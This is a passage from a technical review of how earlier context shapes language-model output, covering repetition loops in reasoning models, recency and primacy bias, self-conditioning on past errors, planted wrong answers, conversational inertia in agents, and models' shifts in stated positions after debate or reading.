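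DITTO targets whole sentences, and shorter phrases still recurred 20 times as often as in human text. The best value of λ also depended on the task, at 0.5 for continuing articles and 0.9 for summarizing news. Every exact repeat of a sentence counts as a mistake in the artificial examples, and Xu and colleagues did not test DITTO on text where such repeats are correct, such as a song's chorus or identical lines in a program.

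### Loops in long reasoning

Loops became less common as models and their training data improved, but they returned with reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before answering. These models often restate facts, check earlier steps and start again, so they have many opportunities to repeat themselves.

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. All nine models looped at low temperatures. With greedy decoding, a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, and one with 32 billion looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose output it was trained on, looped in 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more on hard problems (51%) than on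 easy ones (13%).

The researchers suggest that loops often begin because a model has not learned the correct next step well enough. Suppose the larger model takes the correct step 70% of the time and goes back to the start 30% of the time. If the small model can't distinguish the correct step from four others, it splits the 70% evenly among the five, giving each 14%. Going back, at 30%, is then the most likely single choice, so greedy decoding selects it every time. Self-reinforcement makes the loop harder to leave but need not be what started it.

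The same recent text can lead to a loop in one model and not in another. On one problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating how to sort the letters in a two-letter word. When researchers gave QwQ-32B the text from just before the loop, it continued without looping and made progress on the problem.

A higher temperature helped models leave loops, but small models still wrote much longer responses than large ones. In the task with routes through a network, sampling at a temperature of 1 produced routes 2.7 times as long as a perfect model would have needed, because the probabilities of the correct steps were still too low.

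Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, tested more models on 700 problems designed to cause loops, such as calculating square roots to many digits or analyzing logical paradoxes. Loops of repeated digits occurred in every kind of model, while loops of repeated statements were much more common in open reasoning models (4% to 45% of responses) than in open models without reasoning training (0% to 3%). Some digit loops may not be errors, because long calculations often require repeated digits.

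Commercial models looped less. With reasoning on, the total loop rate was 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. Almost all of the loops were digit loops, and neither model looped on AIME problems.

Unlike Pipis and colleagues, Duan and colleagues found no significant relationship between looping and model size, but their results differed by model family. The looping rate fell from 62% to 50% between the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, while it stayed near 30% at every size in the Qwen3 family. Larger size may therefore reduce looping mainly in models trained on a stronger model's output, which small models have more trouble reproducing.

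Before a statement loop begins repeating exact text, the model often makes the same point in different words and uses "But" and "Wait" more than usual. Duan and colleagues trained a detector on the model's internal numbers, and it caught 64% to 76% of loops, on average more than 1,300 tokens before they started. It also gave a false alarm on 24% to 34% of normal responses. If 5% of all responses looped, a detector with a 75% detection rate and a 30% false-alarm rate would be right in only about 12% of its warnings.

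Some small models released in 2026 still get stuck repeating themselves. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) found that across several models, longer reasoning contained more repeated four-token sequences. Qwen3.5-4B's reasoning was among the longest and most repetitive, and it repeated itself most on the tasks where it performed worst. Some increase is unavoidable in longer text because common phrases recur. But Tiny Aya L2-Thinker, which was trained with the same maximum context length, produced short reasoning with little repetition on easier tasks and wrote more on advanced mathematics.

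## Whether later text counts more than earlier text

In some tasks, the most recent text has the most influence on what a model writes next, much as a model stuck in a loop copies the sentence it has just written. In others, the start of the context has more influence, or the model recovers an early fact more easily than a late one. Researchers call an advantage for late text "recency bias" and an advantage for early text "primacy bias". Here, both terms refer to positions in the context, not to the order of texts in fine-tuning.

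### The last example in a prompt

Early evidence for recency came from few-shot prompts, which show a model a few worked examples before the item it has to answer. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 four short reviews labeled "Positive" or "Negative" and asked it to label another. Reordering the examples alone could raise the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter version from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%.

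They traced much of this instability to two biases. Majority-label bias is a tendency to give the most common label among the examples, and recency bias is a tendency to give the labels near the end. After three positive examples and then a negative one, the last example outweighed the other three, and the model labeled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative although half of them were positive.

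The last example also influenced GPT-3 more than the first when the model completed facts after four examples. It repeated the first example's answer 8.5 percentage points more often than that answer was correct, and the fourth example's answer 16.1 points more often. On a task with 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one. Zhao and colleagues attribute such drops to the model repeating that example's label.

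### Calibration with a content-free input

To correct for these biases, Zhao and colleagues keep the examples and replace the test item with a text that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label the same probability. Any difference is an estimate of the bias, and dividing by it gives the corrected probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i / c_i}{\sum_j p_j / c_j}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of label *i* for the real item and $c_i$ is its probability for the content-free input. With one two-example prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. Suppose it then gives a real review 55% (an invented figure):

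| Label | Content-free input | Review | Review ÷ content-free | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.618 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| Negative | 0.382 | 0.45 | 1.18 | 0.57 |

Calibration changes the answer from positive to negative. With two labels, it raises the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%, which is equivalent to subtracting 0.48 from every item's log-odds. It therefore works well only if the bias shifts all items by about the same amount. That was roughly true of another prompt, where moving the threshold to 68% gave 94% accuracy. Across the tasks, calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

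The method removes any preference that shows up on the content-free input, including one for words that were common in training, so it doesn't isolate recency. It could also remove a preference that the task justifies. If most real reviews are positive and the examples reflect this, an even split between positive and negative is the wrong target for "N/A".

Examples can still skew the answers of much newer models. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the correct answer to multiple-choice questions at each letter from A to D and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst letter. Adding five examples raised the gap from 1.6 to 10.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 but lowered it from 3.6 to 2.2 for GPT-5.2. When the examples also included written reasoning, the gap fell to 1.0 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and rose to 8.1 for GPT-5.2. The options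 always ran from A to D, so this test can't separate a preference for a position from one for a letter.

### Facts at the start, middle and end

The pattern is different when a model has to find a fact in a long context. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. Accuracy was usually highest when this passage came first or last, and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could fall by more than 20%. At worst, with 20 or 30 passages, it was below the 56.1% the model scored with no passages.

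Not every model showed this effect. The smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, favored only the end, while the versions with 13 and 70 billion favored both ends. In a simpler test, models had to look up one random code in a list of pairs. Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly wherever the pair was, but with 300 pairs, the accuracy of one version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell as low as 45.6%. It rose to 100% when the researchers gave the code before the list as well as after it. A transformer processes each position using only the text up to that point, so without the earlier copy, the model had to process the whole list before it reached the code. The same change barely helped with the Wikipedia passages.

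Later tests weaken the case for a general U-shape. *HELMET* (2024) tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with the most recent text, and that on long inputs they often did better with text in the middle than at the start. Li and colleagues repeated the test with 20 documents and found that, in English, scores at the best and worst positions differed by only 2.1 to 6.8 points, with the largest gap in the smallest model. Some of that difference may be noise, since the best of five positions will beat the worst even if position has no effect. The gaps were somewhat larger in other languages, reaching 9.8 points for the smallest model in Spanish.

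Position may matter even less in real search systems. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites evidence that positional bias becomes marginal in these systems, because distracting passages can also occupy the favored positions.

### Why the start has an advantage

Part of the advantage comes from the causal mask, the rule that each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, a study from MIT, showed mathematically how this rule favors early text. Take three tokens, and suppose that each position attends equally to every position it is allowed to read. This table shows how much of the information at the third position comes from each token:

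| Layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

After one layer, the second position holds a blend of the first two tokens, so when the third position attends to it in the next layer, the third position receives more of the first token. Each further layer adds indirect routes from the first token, and in the theory that token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows.

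Most transformers also use positional encodings, which tell the model where tokens are and can favor nearby ones. One kind lowers the attention score by a fixed amount *m* for each token of distance. Wu and colleagues calculate that the most influential token is then about

$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^m - 1}$$

positions back, where *t* is the number of layers. With *m* at 0.5, this is 3 tokens back for 2 layers and 49 for 32 layers. A stronger preference for nearby text pulls the peak towards the end, and more layers push it back towards the start.

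Theories differ on whether this architecture also explains the weak middle. In Wu and colleagues' small networks, the U-shape appeared only after training on data in which the answer was always at the start or the end. However, their equations leave out residual connections, which carry each position's existing information forward alongside what attention adds. According to *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026), these connections give the end its advantage, so the weak middle is present before any training. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues also include residual connections in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) and often get a U-shape.

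*Lost in the Middle* (2025), which shares its main title with Liu and colleagues' paper, instead emphasizes what the training tasks require. Training on tasks that required recall from far back produced primacy, training on tasks that required recent information produced recency, and training on both produced the U-shape. The two accounts are compatible if the architecture sets an initial tendency that training then strengthens or weakens, but neither predicts how large the gap will be in a particular trained model.

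### Separating position from meaning

In ordinary text, the first and last sentences often differ in content from those in the middle. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, removed this difference by using random tokens. They repeated one "anchor" token several times, with a different random sequence after each copy, and ended the prompt with the anchor again. They measured the probability the model gave to each token that had followed an earlier copy. Across thousands of random prompts, these tokens differed on average only in position.

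All seven models favored tokens that had followed the anchor, as a model with induction heads would, but which copy had the most influence varied by model. Mistral favored late copies and Falcon-Mamba favored early ones. Gemma favored copies in the middle when there were few and copies at the end when there were many.

Falcon-Mamba is a state-space model, which has no attention heads and instead compresses the text so far into a summary of fixed size. A causal mask on attention therefore can't explain its bias toward early text, so primacy must have more than one cause.

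In a second experiment, the anchor appeared in five short sequences, each with its own tokens before and after the anchor. The prompt ended with one of the preceding tokens, followed by the anchor. According to the abstract, retrieval was weakest for sequences in the middle. But in the detailed results, retrieval in four of the models was generally strongest near the end and weaker for earlier sequences, so this experiment is better evidence for recency than for a U-shape.

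### Old values and new values

Sometimes the context contains several answers to the same question, such as a patient's blood pressure at different times. Psychologists use "proactive interference" to mean that earlier information makes later information harder to recall, and "retroactive interference" to mean the reverse.

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) compared how well 39 models recalled earlier and later values. Each prompt listed values for 46 categories, for example "visual art: impressionism" and later "visual art: baroque". Every category received between 3 and 300 values, with the updates for different categories mixed together. They then asked for either the first or the latest value in each category, using the same lists for both questions.

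With three values per category, average accuracy was about 94% for both questions. With 300, it was 24.6% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Chattaraj and Raj summarized each model's accuracy across all list lengths as a score with a maximum of about 188. Every model scored higher for the first value, by an average of 69.5 points. The standard deviation of this gap across models was about 40, so the effect size (Cohen's *d*) was 1.73, which is very large. By contrast, people in comparable experiments usually have more trouble with the older information.

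The gap varied widely, from 178.4 against 170.3 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 186.4 against 22.0 for OpenAI's o1. A model would score 22.0 if it had perfect accuracy for three values and zero accuracy for ten or more. Such a sudden collapse may have a cause other than gradually increasing competition from old values.

The two questions also differ in how hard the values are to find. The first values all appear in the opening 46 pairs, but with random mixing the latest values would be spread over roughly the last 200. The order of the updates seems to matter. In an earlier version of the latest-value test, reported in *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025), accuracy fell steadily as the number of randomly mixed updates grew. When the updates came in strict sequence, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a threshold and then dropped abruptly.

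The wrong answers only partly support primacy. When Chattaraj and Raj asked for the latest value, 56.1% of the errors were other values from the right category, and 42.5% contained no value. The wrong values came mostly from near the start of short lists, but in long lists their average position was close to the middle, as it would be if the models picked old values almost at random. The models may therefore have been unable to identify the latest value, with no particular bias toward the first.

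### What each test measures

| What the model has to do | Text with the advantage | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a label after a few examples | The last example, in GPT-3 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Copy a token that followed a repeated one | Depends on the model | Bajaj and colleagues |
| Find a fact in one of several passages | The start and end in 2023, with small gaps in 2026 | Liu and colleagues; Li and colleagues |
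| Choose between many values for the same category | The first value | Chattaraj and Raj |

The first and last rows seem to conflict because the studies tested different things. Zhao and colleagues measured an unrequested influence, while Chattaraj and Raj measured whether a model could return the value they requested. A model can lean towards the last label it read and still fail to identify the latest of 300 values. The amount of competing text also differed. GPT-3 had only four examples, and with three values per category the 39 models showed almost no average difference between first and latest. Sometimes position has no detectable effect, as with the earlier verdicts in the history of Temkit's model judges.

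Studies also disagree on whether reasoning reduces position bias. Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 was almost immune to it when it reasoned at length. In Chattaraj and Raj's test, the six reasoning models did better than the others on first values (178 against 150) but worse on latest values (about 55 against 91). Those six were mostly older models, and they had to choose between competing values instead of finding a single relevant passage. Either difference could explain the conflict.

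The effect of model size is also unsettled. Wang and Sun found that larger models were better at recalling the latest value, with size explaining 26% of the variation between models. Chattaraj and Raj found that size explained only 6%, which was not statistically significant, although it explained 49% of the variation in recalling first values. They had to estimate the sizes of commercial models, and they listed GPT-5-nano at 2.5 trillion parameters, the same as GPT-5. Testing models of known size from a single family would be more informative.

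## Mistakes, actions and opinions carried over from earlier turns

In a long task, a wrong answer that stays in the context can affect later steps in two ways. The model may build on it, which carries the error forward. The model may also become more likely to make new mistakes, even when it could easily continue correctly from the wrong answer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call the second effect self-conditioning and present a task designed to measure it.

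### The running-sum task

The model first receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn, the user names a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the running total and replies with only the new total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

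Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by the change from the model's previous answer, so a single mistake doesn't make every later turn count as wrong. If the model writes 58 instead of 57 and the next step is to subtract 64, a reply of −6 counts as correct, because 58 − 64 is −6.

If a model had the same accuracy *p* in every turn, its chance of completing *t* turns without a mistake would be $p^t$. This chance would fall to one half after

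$$t = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

turns, which is 69 turns for an accuracy of 99% and 693 for 99.9%. The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and all but the smallest in each family were almost perfect in the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on.

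### Separating errors from length

To find out whether mistakes or the growing length of the context caused the decline, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Let $a_1$ be the accuracy in the first turn and $a_{100}(e)$ the accuracy at turn 100 when a share *e* of the earlier answers is wrong. Then

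$$\text{effect of length} = a_1 - a_{100}(0) \qquad \text{effect of errors} = a_{100}(0) - a_{100}(e)$$

Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when the history contained no errors, and it fell further as the share of errors in the history rose.

Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories that contained errors. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors. Their accuracy still fell consistently as the researchers added errors to the history.

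The result is unlikely to come from models correcting their old mistakes. A model that went back to the true total would get that turn wrong, because the change from its previous answer would not match the new word's number, and more errors in the history would give it more chances to do this. But in a separate test, even the large models couldn't reliably add the numbers for more than six words in a single turn without writing out their reasoning, so they could hardly have recalculated a total from 100 turns.

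Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning happens for the same reason that models learn from examples in a prompt. In both cases the model writes a likely continuation, and a transcript full of wrong totals will probably continue with another wrong total. Larger models are better at detecting such patterns, which could explain why increasing model size doesn't reduce self-conditioning. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

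### What reduced self-conditioning

The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models used their thinking mode, in which they write out reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, had made these models less likely to continue patterns in the context. Another is that the system removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models work on each turn more independently. The models didn't mention their earlier answers in their reasoning.

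Asking an ordinary model to think step by step did not prevent self-conditioning. Gemma3 models still showed it when their history contained artificial reasoning with errors. This test is harder to interpret because the errors can be in the lookup, the addition or both. The reasoning had to stay in the history because the models stopped writing any when it was left out.

Telling models to check the previous total before each new step helped Gemma3 in early turns, but the extra text soon filled the context. Qwen3's thinking models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better, and shorter histories gave better results. This suits a running sum because the model needs only the latest total to continue, but many tasks depend on earlier details.

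Sinha and colleagues looked for the same effect in more realistic tasks by reading records of failed attempts that other researchers had annotated. They judged that about 20% of the failures in GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% in an online shopping test and 48% in a test of household tasks. This evidence is weaker than the running-sum results because nobody replayed the attempts with the mistakes corrected. An agent may have repeated a failed action because it couldn't find a better one.

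### A wrong number that persists

A later experiment shows the other way a mistake can carry over. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, a 400-step ledger task. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had processed so far, add two numbers and report whether the record's code had appeared before. On its own, the count was never wrong in 8,000 steps on either of two computers.

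At about step 100, Serval then changed one of the model's answers so that its count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number, and 16 to 20 steps later the count was still 10 too high. When each later message began with a reminder of the last correct count, all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps.

The model kept adding one correctly and made no new mistake, so this is not self-conditioning. All these later steps would count as correct under the running-sum task's scoring. The model was also partly following instructions, since the task required it to carry the previous value forward.

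The reminder also worked under harder conditions. Irrelevant text before every message caused counting errors in 15 of 20 runs of 200 steps. Adding the reminder at every step prevented errors in all 20 runs, while adding neutral text of the same length instead left errors in 19. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. The count then stayed correct to the end in four of 15 runs. In another four, it recovered for at least five steps but later failed again, and in five it never recovered. In the other two, it recovered only briefly or the run ended too soon to tell. The experimenter who supplied the reminders knew the right count, so a real system would need another trustworthy source, such as ordinary software that counts the records.

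The same study gives a little evidence that performance can decline without any earlier errors. Serval looked only at steps where the model had made no mistake of any kind so far. Errors in recognising repeated codes rose from 3 in 2,682 steps in the first half of the task to 5 in 385 in the second half, and the other computer gave similar figures. Five errors are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result agrees with the effect of length in the running-sum task.

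### Wrong answers to the same question

In both of these tasks, each turn asks for something new. The context may bias the model more when it contains a wrong answer to the question the model has to answer. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pigeonholing* by placing a wrong answer either in the user's message ("I think the correct answer is 12") or in earlier turns, as if the model had given it. Nobody in the conversation pointed out the error.

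For mathematics, they used 43 problems about shapes, such as how many pieces result from certain cuts. The planted answer was the model's own most common mistake on that problem, or a random number if it had never made one. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Model | No planted answer | Wrong answer in two earlier replies | Wrong answer suggested by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
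| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 79.3% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 38.1% | 41.3% |

Nam and colleagues report that accuracy fell by an average of 37% for earlier replies and 39% for user suggestions, relative to each model's original accuracy. In percentage points, the average drops are about 20 and 22. The drops varied widely between models. GPT-4.1 lost more than 60% of its correct answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 6% or 19%, depending on the condition.

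In coding, the average relative drop for the same three models was 36% after five earlier replies with incorrect code and 45% after an incorrect suggestion from the user. Each model worked on 50 problems that it had failed on its first attempt, so the drops may not apply to routine problems.

Repeating the mistake made matters worse. In this test, three small models answered multiple-choice questions from six exams on science, general knowledge and social situations. The planted answer was a wrong option picked at random, so it was not necessarily one that the model found tempting. The table gives average accuracy across the exams:

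| Model | No mistake | One earlier mistake | Five earlier mistakes | Mistake by the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.0% | 48.1% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.2% | 24.2% | 15.7% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1% | 58.8% | 49.3% | 50.0% |

The first mistake lowered accuracy more than any later one. For Gemma-2-2B, the drop was 17 points, twice as much as the next four mistakes combined.

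The effect also varied greatly by exam. Five mistakes lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 97.0% to 95.2% on school science questions, but from 40.9% to 15.2% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Random guessing would score 25% on GPQA-Diamond, but a model can score lower by copying the planted answer, which is always wrong.

Much of the drop comes from copying. Nam and colleagues tested seven small models on GPQA-Diamond. After ten earlier mistakes, between 75% and 99% of the models' wrong answers were the planted one. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have given 33%.

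The researchers conclude that being good at a problem gives a model little protection from a planted answer, but their results varied by model. GPT-4.1's accuracy on a mathematics problem with the planted answer was almost unrelated to its accuracy without it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlations were between 0.52 and 0.74, so these models tended to keep solving the problems they usually solved without the planted answer.

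### Fewer alternatives after a correct example

A correct example in the context can also stop a model from considering other solutions. Nam and colleagues tested this with five programming problems. In one, three cards with the letters a, b and c lie in a row, and the program has to decide whether swapping two of them can put the letters in order. Claude's usual program counts the letters that are out of place. The researchers' example instead lists all six possible orders with the answer for each.

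After five earlier replies with this example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a list in all 50 of its new programs for one problem. Across all five problems, it used the example's approach in 213 of 250 programs, and in none without the example. GPT-4.1 used the example's approach in only 51 programs after the same history, but in 150 when the user suggested the example. Gemini 2.5 Pro often chose the example's approach to one problem even without seeing the example, and the earlier replies raised its total only from 36 to 40.

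The models could copy an example's approach without copying its code exactly. One example, as printed in the paper, calls a function that doesn't exist. Claude kept the approach but corrected the function name.

With open-ended questions, the range of answers sometimes narrowed sharply. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 49 different answers in 50 attempts at a question from PRISM, a collection of real users' prompts. With five copies of one of its answers in the context, it averaged eight. GPT-4.1's average barely changed, falling from 48 to 46.

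People often repeat a question because they want a different idea. A model that has given the same answer five times is being consistent if it gives it a sixth time, but the earlier answers have made it less useful to these people, even though none of those answers was wrong. Exact copies strengthen the tendency that produces loops of repeated text, so the result may overstate how much one earlier answer would affect the model in an ordinary conversation.

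### Training with planted errors

Nam and colleagues used reinforcement learning to try to make models more resistant to wrong answers in their context. Ordinarily, a model answers a question, software checks the answer, and training adjusts the weights to make correct answers more likely. In their version, many of the questions came with a wrong answer in the context, and the model had to answer correctly despite it to earn a reward. They trained three small models on a science exam and an exam about social situations, then tested them on those two exams and four others.

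Accuracy was 43% higher than after ordinary reinforcement learning when the model's earlier turns contained wrong answers, and 60% higher when the user made a wrong suggestion. These gains are relative, so the 60% gain is a rise in average accuracy from about 33% to 52%. Adding planted errors to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, led to smaller gains of 34% and 35%.

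Training with planted errors improved Qwen3-4B by about 18 to 21 points on the social exams but not at all on the science and general knowledge exams. Part of the gain for Qwen2.5-3B reflects how badly the model did after ordinary reinforcement learning. When the user made a wrong suggestion, its score on school science fell from 71.6% to 14.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning, compared with 91.5% after training with planted errors.

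The models may also have learned the shortcut of rejecting any planted answer, since the planted answers were always wrong. After training, Gemma-2-2B scored 33.8% on GPQA-Diamond with three planted mistakes but only 14.1% on its first attempt without any. A model that ruled out the planted option and guessed among the other three would score 33.3%. The two Qwen models did not show this pattern. Researchers could check for the shortcut by planting correct answers and seeing whether the trained models reject them, but the reported tests used only planted mistakes and the models' own previous attempts.

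Learning to resist planted errors also didn't reliably help models recover from their own. With three attempts at GPQA-Diamond and no feedback, Qwen3-4B scored 54.0% both before and after the training. Nam and colleagues point out that ignoring a bad answer is a different skill from solving a problem the model couldn't solve the first time.

### Is thinking a general cure?

The mathematics test is evidence that thinking before answering doesn't protect every model from earlier mistakes, although the result with Qwen3 suggests that it can. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use up to 2,048 tokens for thinking and still lost 24 to 27 percentage points. GPT-4.1 has no thinking mode, and Nam and colleagues don't state whether Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the smallest drops, was thinking.

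The two tests differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Each step in the running-sum task takes one lookup and one addition, and a model can do both without considering whether its past answers were right. In the mathematics test, the planted answer is a possible answer to the problem the model is solving, and the problems were hard enough that Gemini got a third of them wrong even without a planted answer. The thinking limit may also have been too low for some of these problems. Without results for Gemini at other limits, it is unclear whether thinking reduced the effect of the planted answers.

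Thinking removed self-conditioning in one family of models on one easy task, which is too little evidence to conclude that thinking models ignore wrong answers in general. Longer reasoning also did not reliably reduce numeric anchoring.

### Agents that repeat their earlier actions

An agent is a model that chooses an action, reads the result and then chooses again. In a maze, an agent might walk into the same dead end several times, even though it reads each time that the way is blocked. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* that agents treat their own earlier replies as examples to follow, like the worked examples in a prompt. The paper's term for this is conversational inertia.

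When writing a reply, the model gave unusually high attention to tokens at about the same position in its previous replies. While writing the tenth token, for instance, it focused on tokens around the tenth position. A chart with the new reply along one side and an old reply along the other shows this as a diagonal line. As the history grew, the share of attention on the model's own earlier replies rose steadily, while the share on the results of its actions stayed about the same.

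The attention pattern alone doesn't show that the model is imitating itself harmfully. Agents usually write every reply in the same format, so the tenth tokens of two replies often have the same role. Changing how much history the agent can see gives better evidence.

### Trimming the history

Wan and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in eight environments, which included mazes, household tasks, online shopping and games. An agent could keep its full history or only the last six rounds. In a third method, called clipping, the history grew to 12 rounds, then the system deleted all but the latest one and let it grow again. Clipping and the six-round window give the agent about the same amount of history on average. The table shows average scores out of 100:

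| Model | Full history | Last six rounds | Clipping | Clipping after preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 72.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | not tested |

The full history gave the worst average for all three models. In the maze, Qwen3-8B scored 39 with its full history and 83 with clipping. But GPT-4o-mini did better with the full history in household tasks (62.0 against 54.5) and online shopping (45.5 against 39.8).

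Replacing the deleted rounds with a summary written by a model gave no clear advantage over deleting them. The average was 68.8 for Qwen3-8B, 57.9 for Llama and 67.5 for GPT-4o-mini. Wan and colleagues infer that summaries help agents mainly by removing old replies, and that their text adds little.

With clipping, the model also processed its input two to seven times as fast as with the six-round window. A system can store its calculations for the start of a text and reuse them as long as that start stays the same. The window changes the start every time by dropping the oldest round, while clipping changes it only when it deletes something.

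These comparisons don't fully separate the effect of inertia from that of history length. No condition kept the history long while replacing unhelpful actions with good ones, as the running-sum experiment did with errors. Length alone is a less likely explanation because clipping and the window leave histories of similar average length. But clipping also gives the agent some rounds with almost no history, and those rounds may matter more than the average length.

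### Preference training for agents

The last column of the table comes from a method that changes the model's weights. At each point in a task, Wan and colleagues had the model choose one action with its full history and another with only recent rounds. If the actions differed, they trained the model to prefer the second. They used DPO, which minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(a_s \mid c)}{\pi_0(a_s \mid c)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(a_l \mid c)}{\pi_0(a_l \mid c)}\right)$$

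Here $a_s$ is the action chosen with the short history, $a_l$ is the one chosen with the long history, and *c* is the short history, which the model sees in both cases. π is the probability that the model now gives an action, and $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave before training. σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. When training starts, π equals $\pi_0$ and the loss is 0.693. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of $a_s$ and halving that of $a_l$ would lower the loss to 0.626.

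The agent always carried out the action chosen with the long history, so the training examples came from situations where an agent is likely to be stuck and needs to do something different. No one has to judge which action was better, because the method assumes that the short history led to the better one. This assumption is plausible on average because agents given six rounds of history outscored those given the full history.

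The gain from training depended on which history lengths were compared. Teaching Qwen3-8B to prefer actions based on six rounds over those based on the full history raised its score with clipping from 68.9 to 72.5. Teaching it to prefer actions based on one round over those based on six raised the score only to 70.3. The training reduced diagonal attention by more than 10%, and the model's scores on general knowledge and science exams barely changed.

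The preference training barely changed Llama-3.1-8B's average, which moved by −0.4 to +0.6 points depending on how much history it was given, while Qwen3-8B gained 2.0 to 4.6 points. Trimming the history therefore has broader support than the preference training. None of the models in these tests used a thinking mode, so it is unknown whether thinking would reduce inertia.

### Opinions after debate, persuasion and reading

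Text from earlier in a session can also change the position a model takes on a moral or political question. Geng and colleagues tested this with four activities, using the before-and-after design described in the section on measurement. In a debate, two models argued for opposite sides. In persuasion, one model tried to change the other's position over ten rounds. In the other two activities, the model either read a long text or searched the web and took notes, and nobody tried to persuade it.

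Each cell gives the percentage of cases in which the model's stated position changed, followed by the percentage in which its choice of tools changed. The persuasion column shows results for a persuader that relied on information.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
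| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

The debate and persuasion columns can't be compared directly with the reading and research columns, because the questions were different. Debate and persuasion used moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns. The researchers chose safety requests that one model accepted and another refused, so these were already borderline. Reading and research used 51 political questions on topics such as gun control. Grok 4's 27.2% covers all 51, which helps explain why it is far lower than the 90% in the ten-question test described earlier.

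GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its stated positions on political questions after reading, but only 1.7% after web research. Sampling alone can therefore explain little of the change after reading, and most of it is probably a real effect. Its choice of tools changed about as often after research (9.9%) as after reading (10.1%), so the same comparison doesn't support a real effect there.

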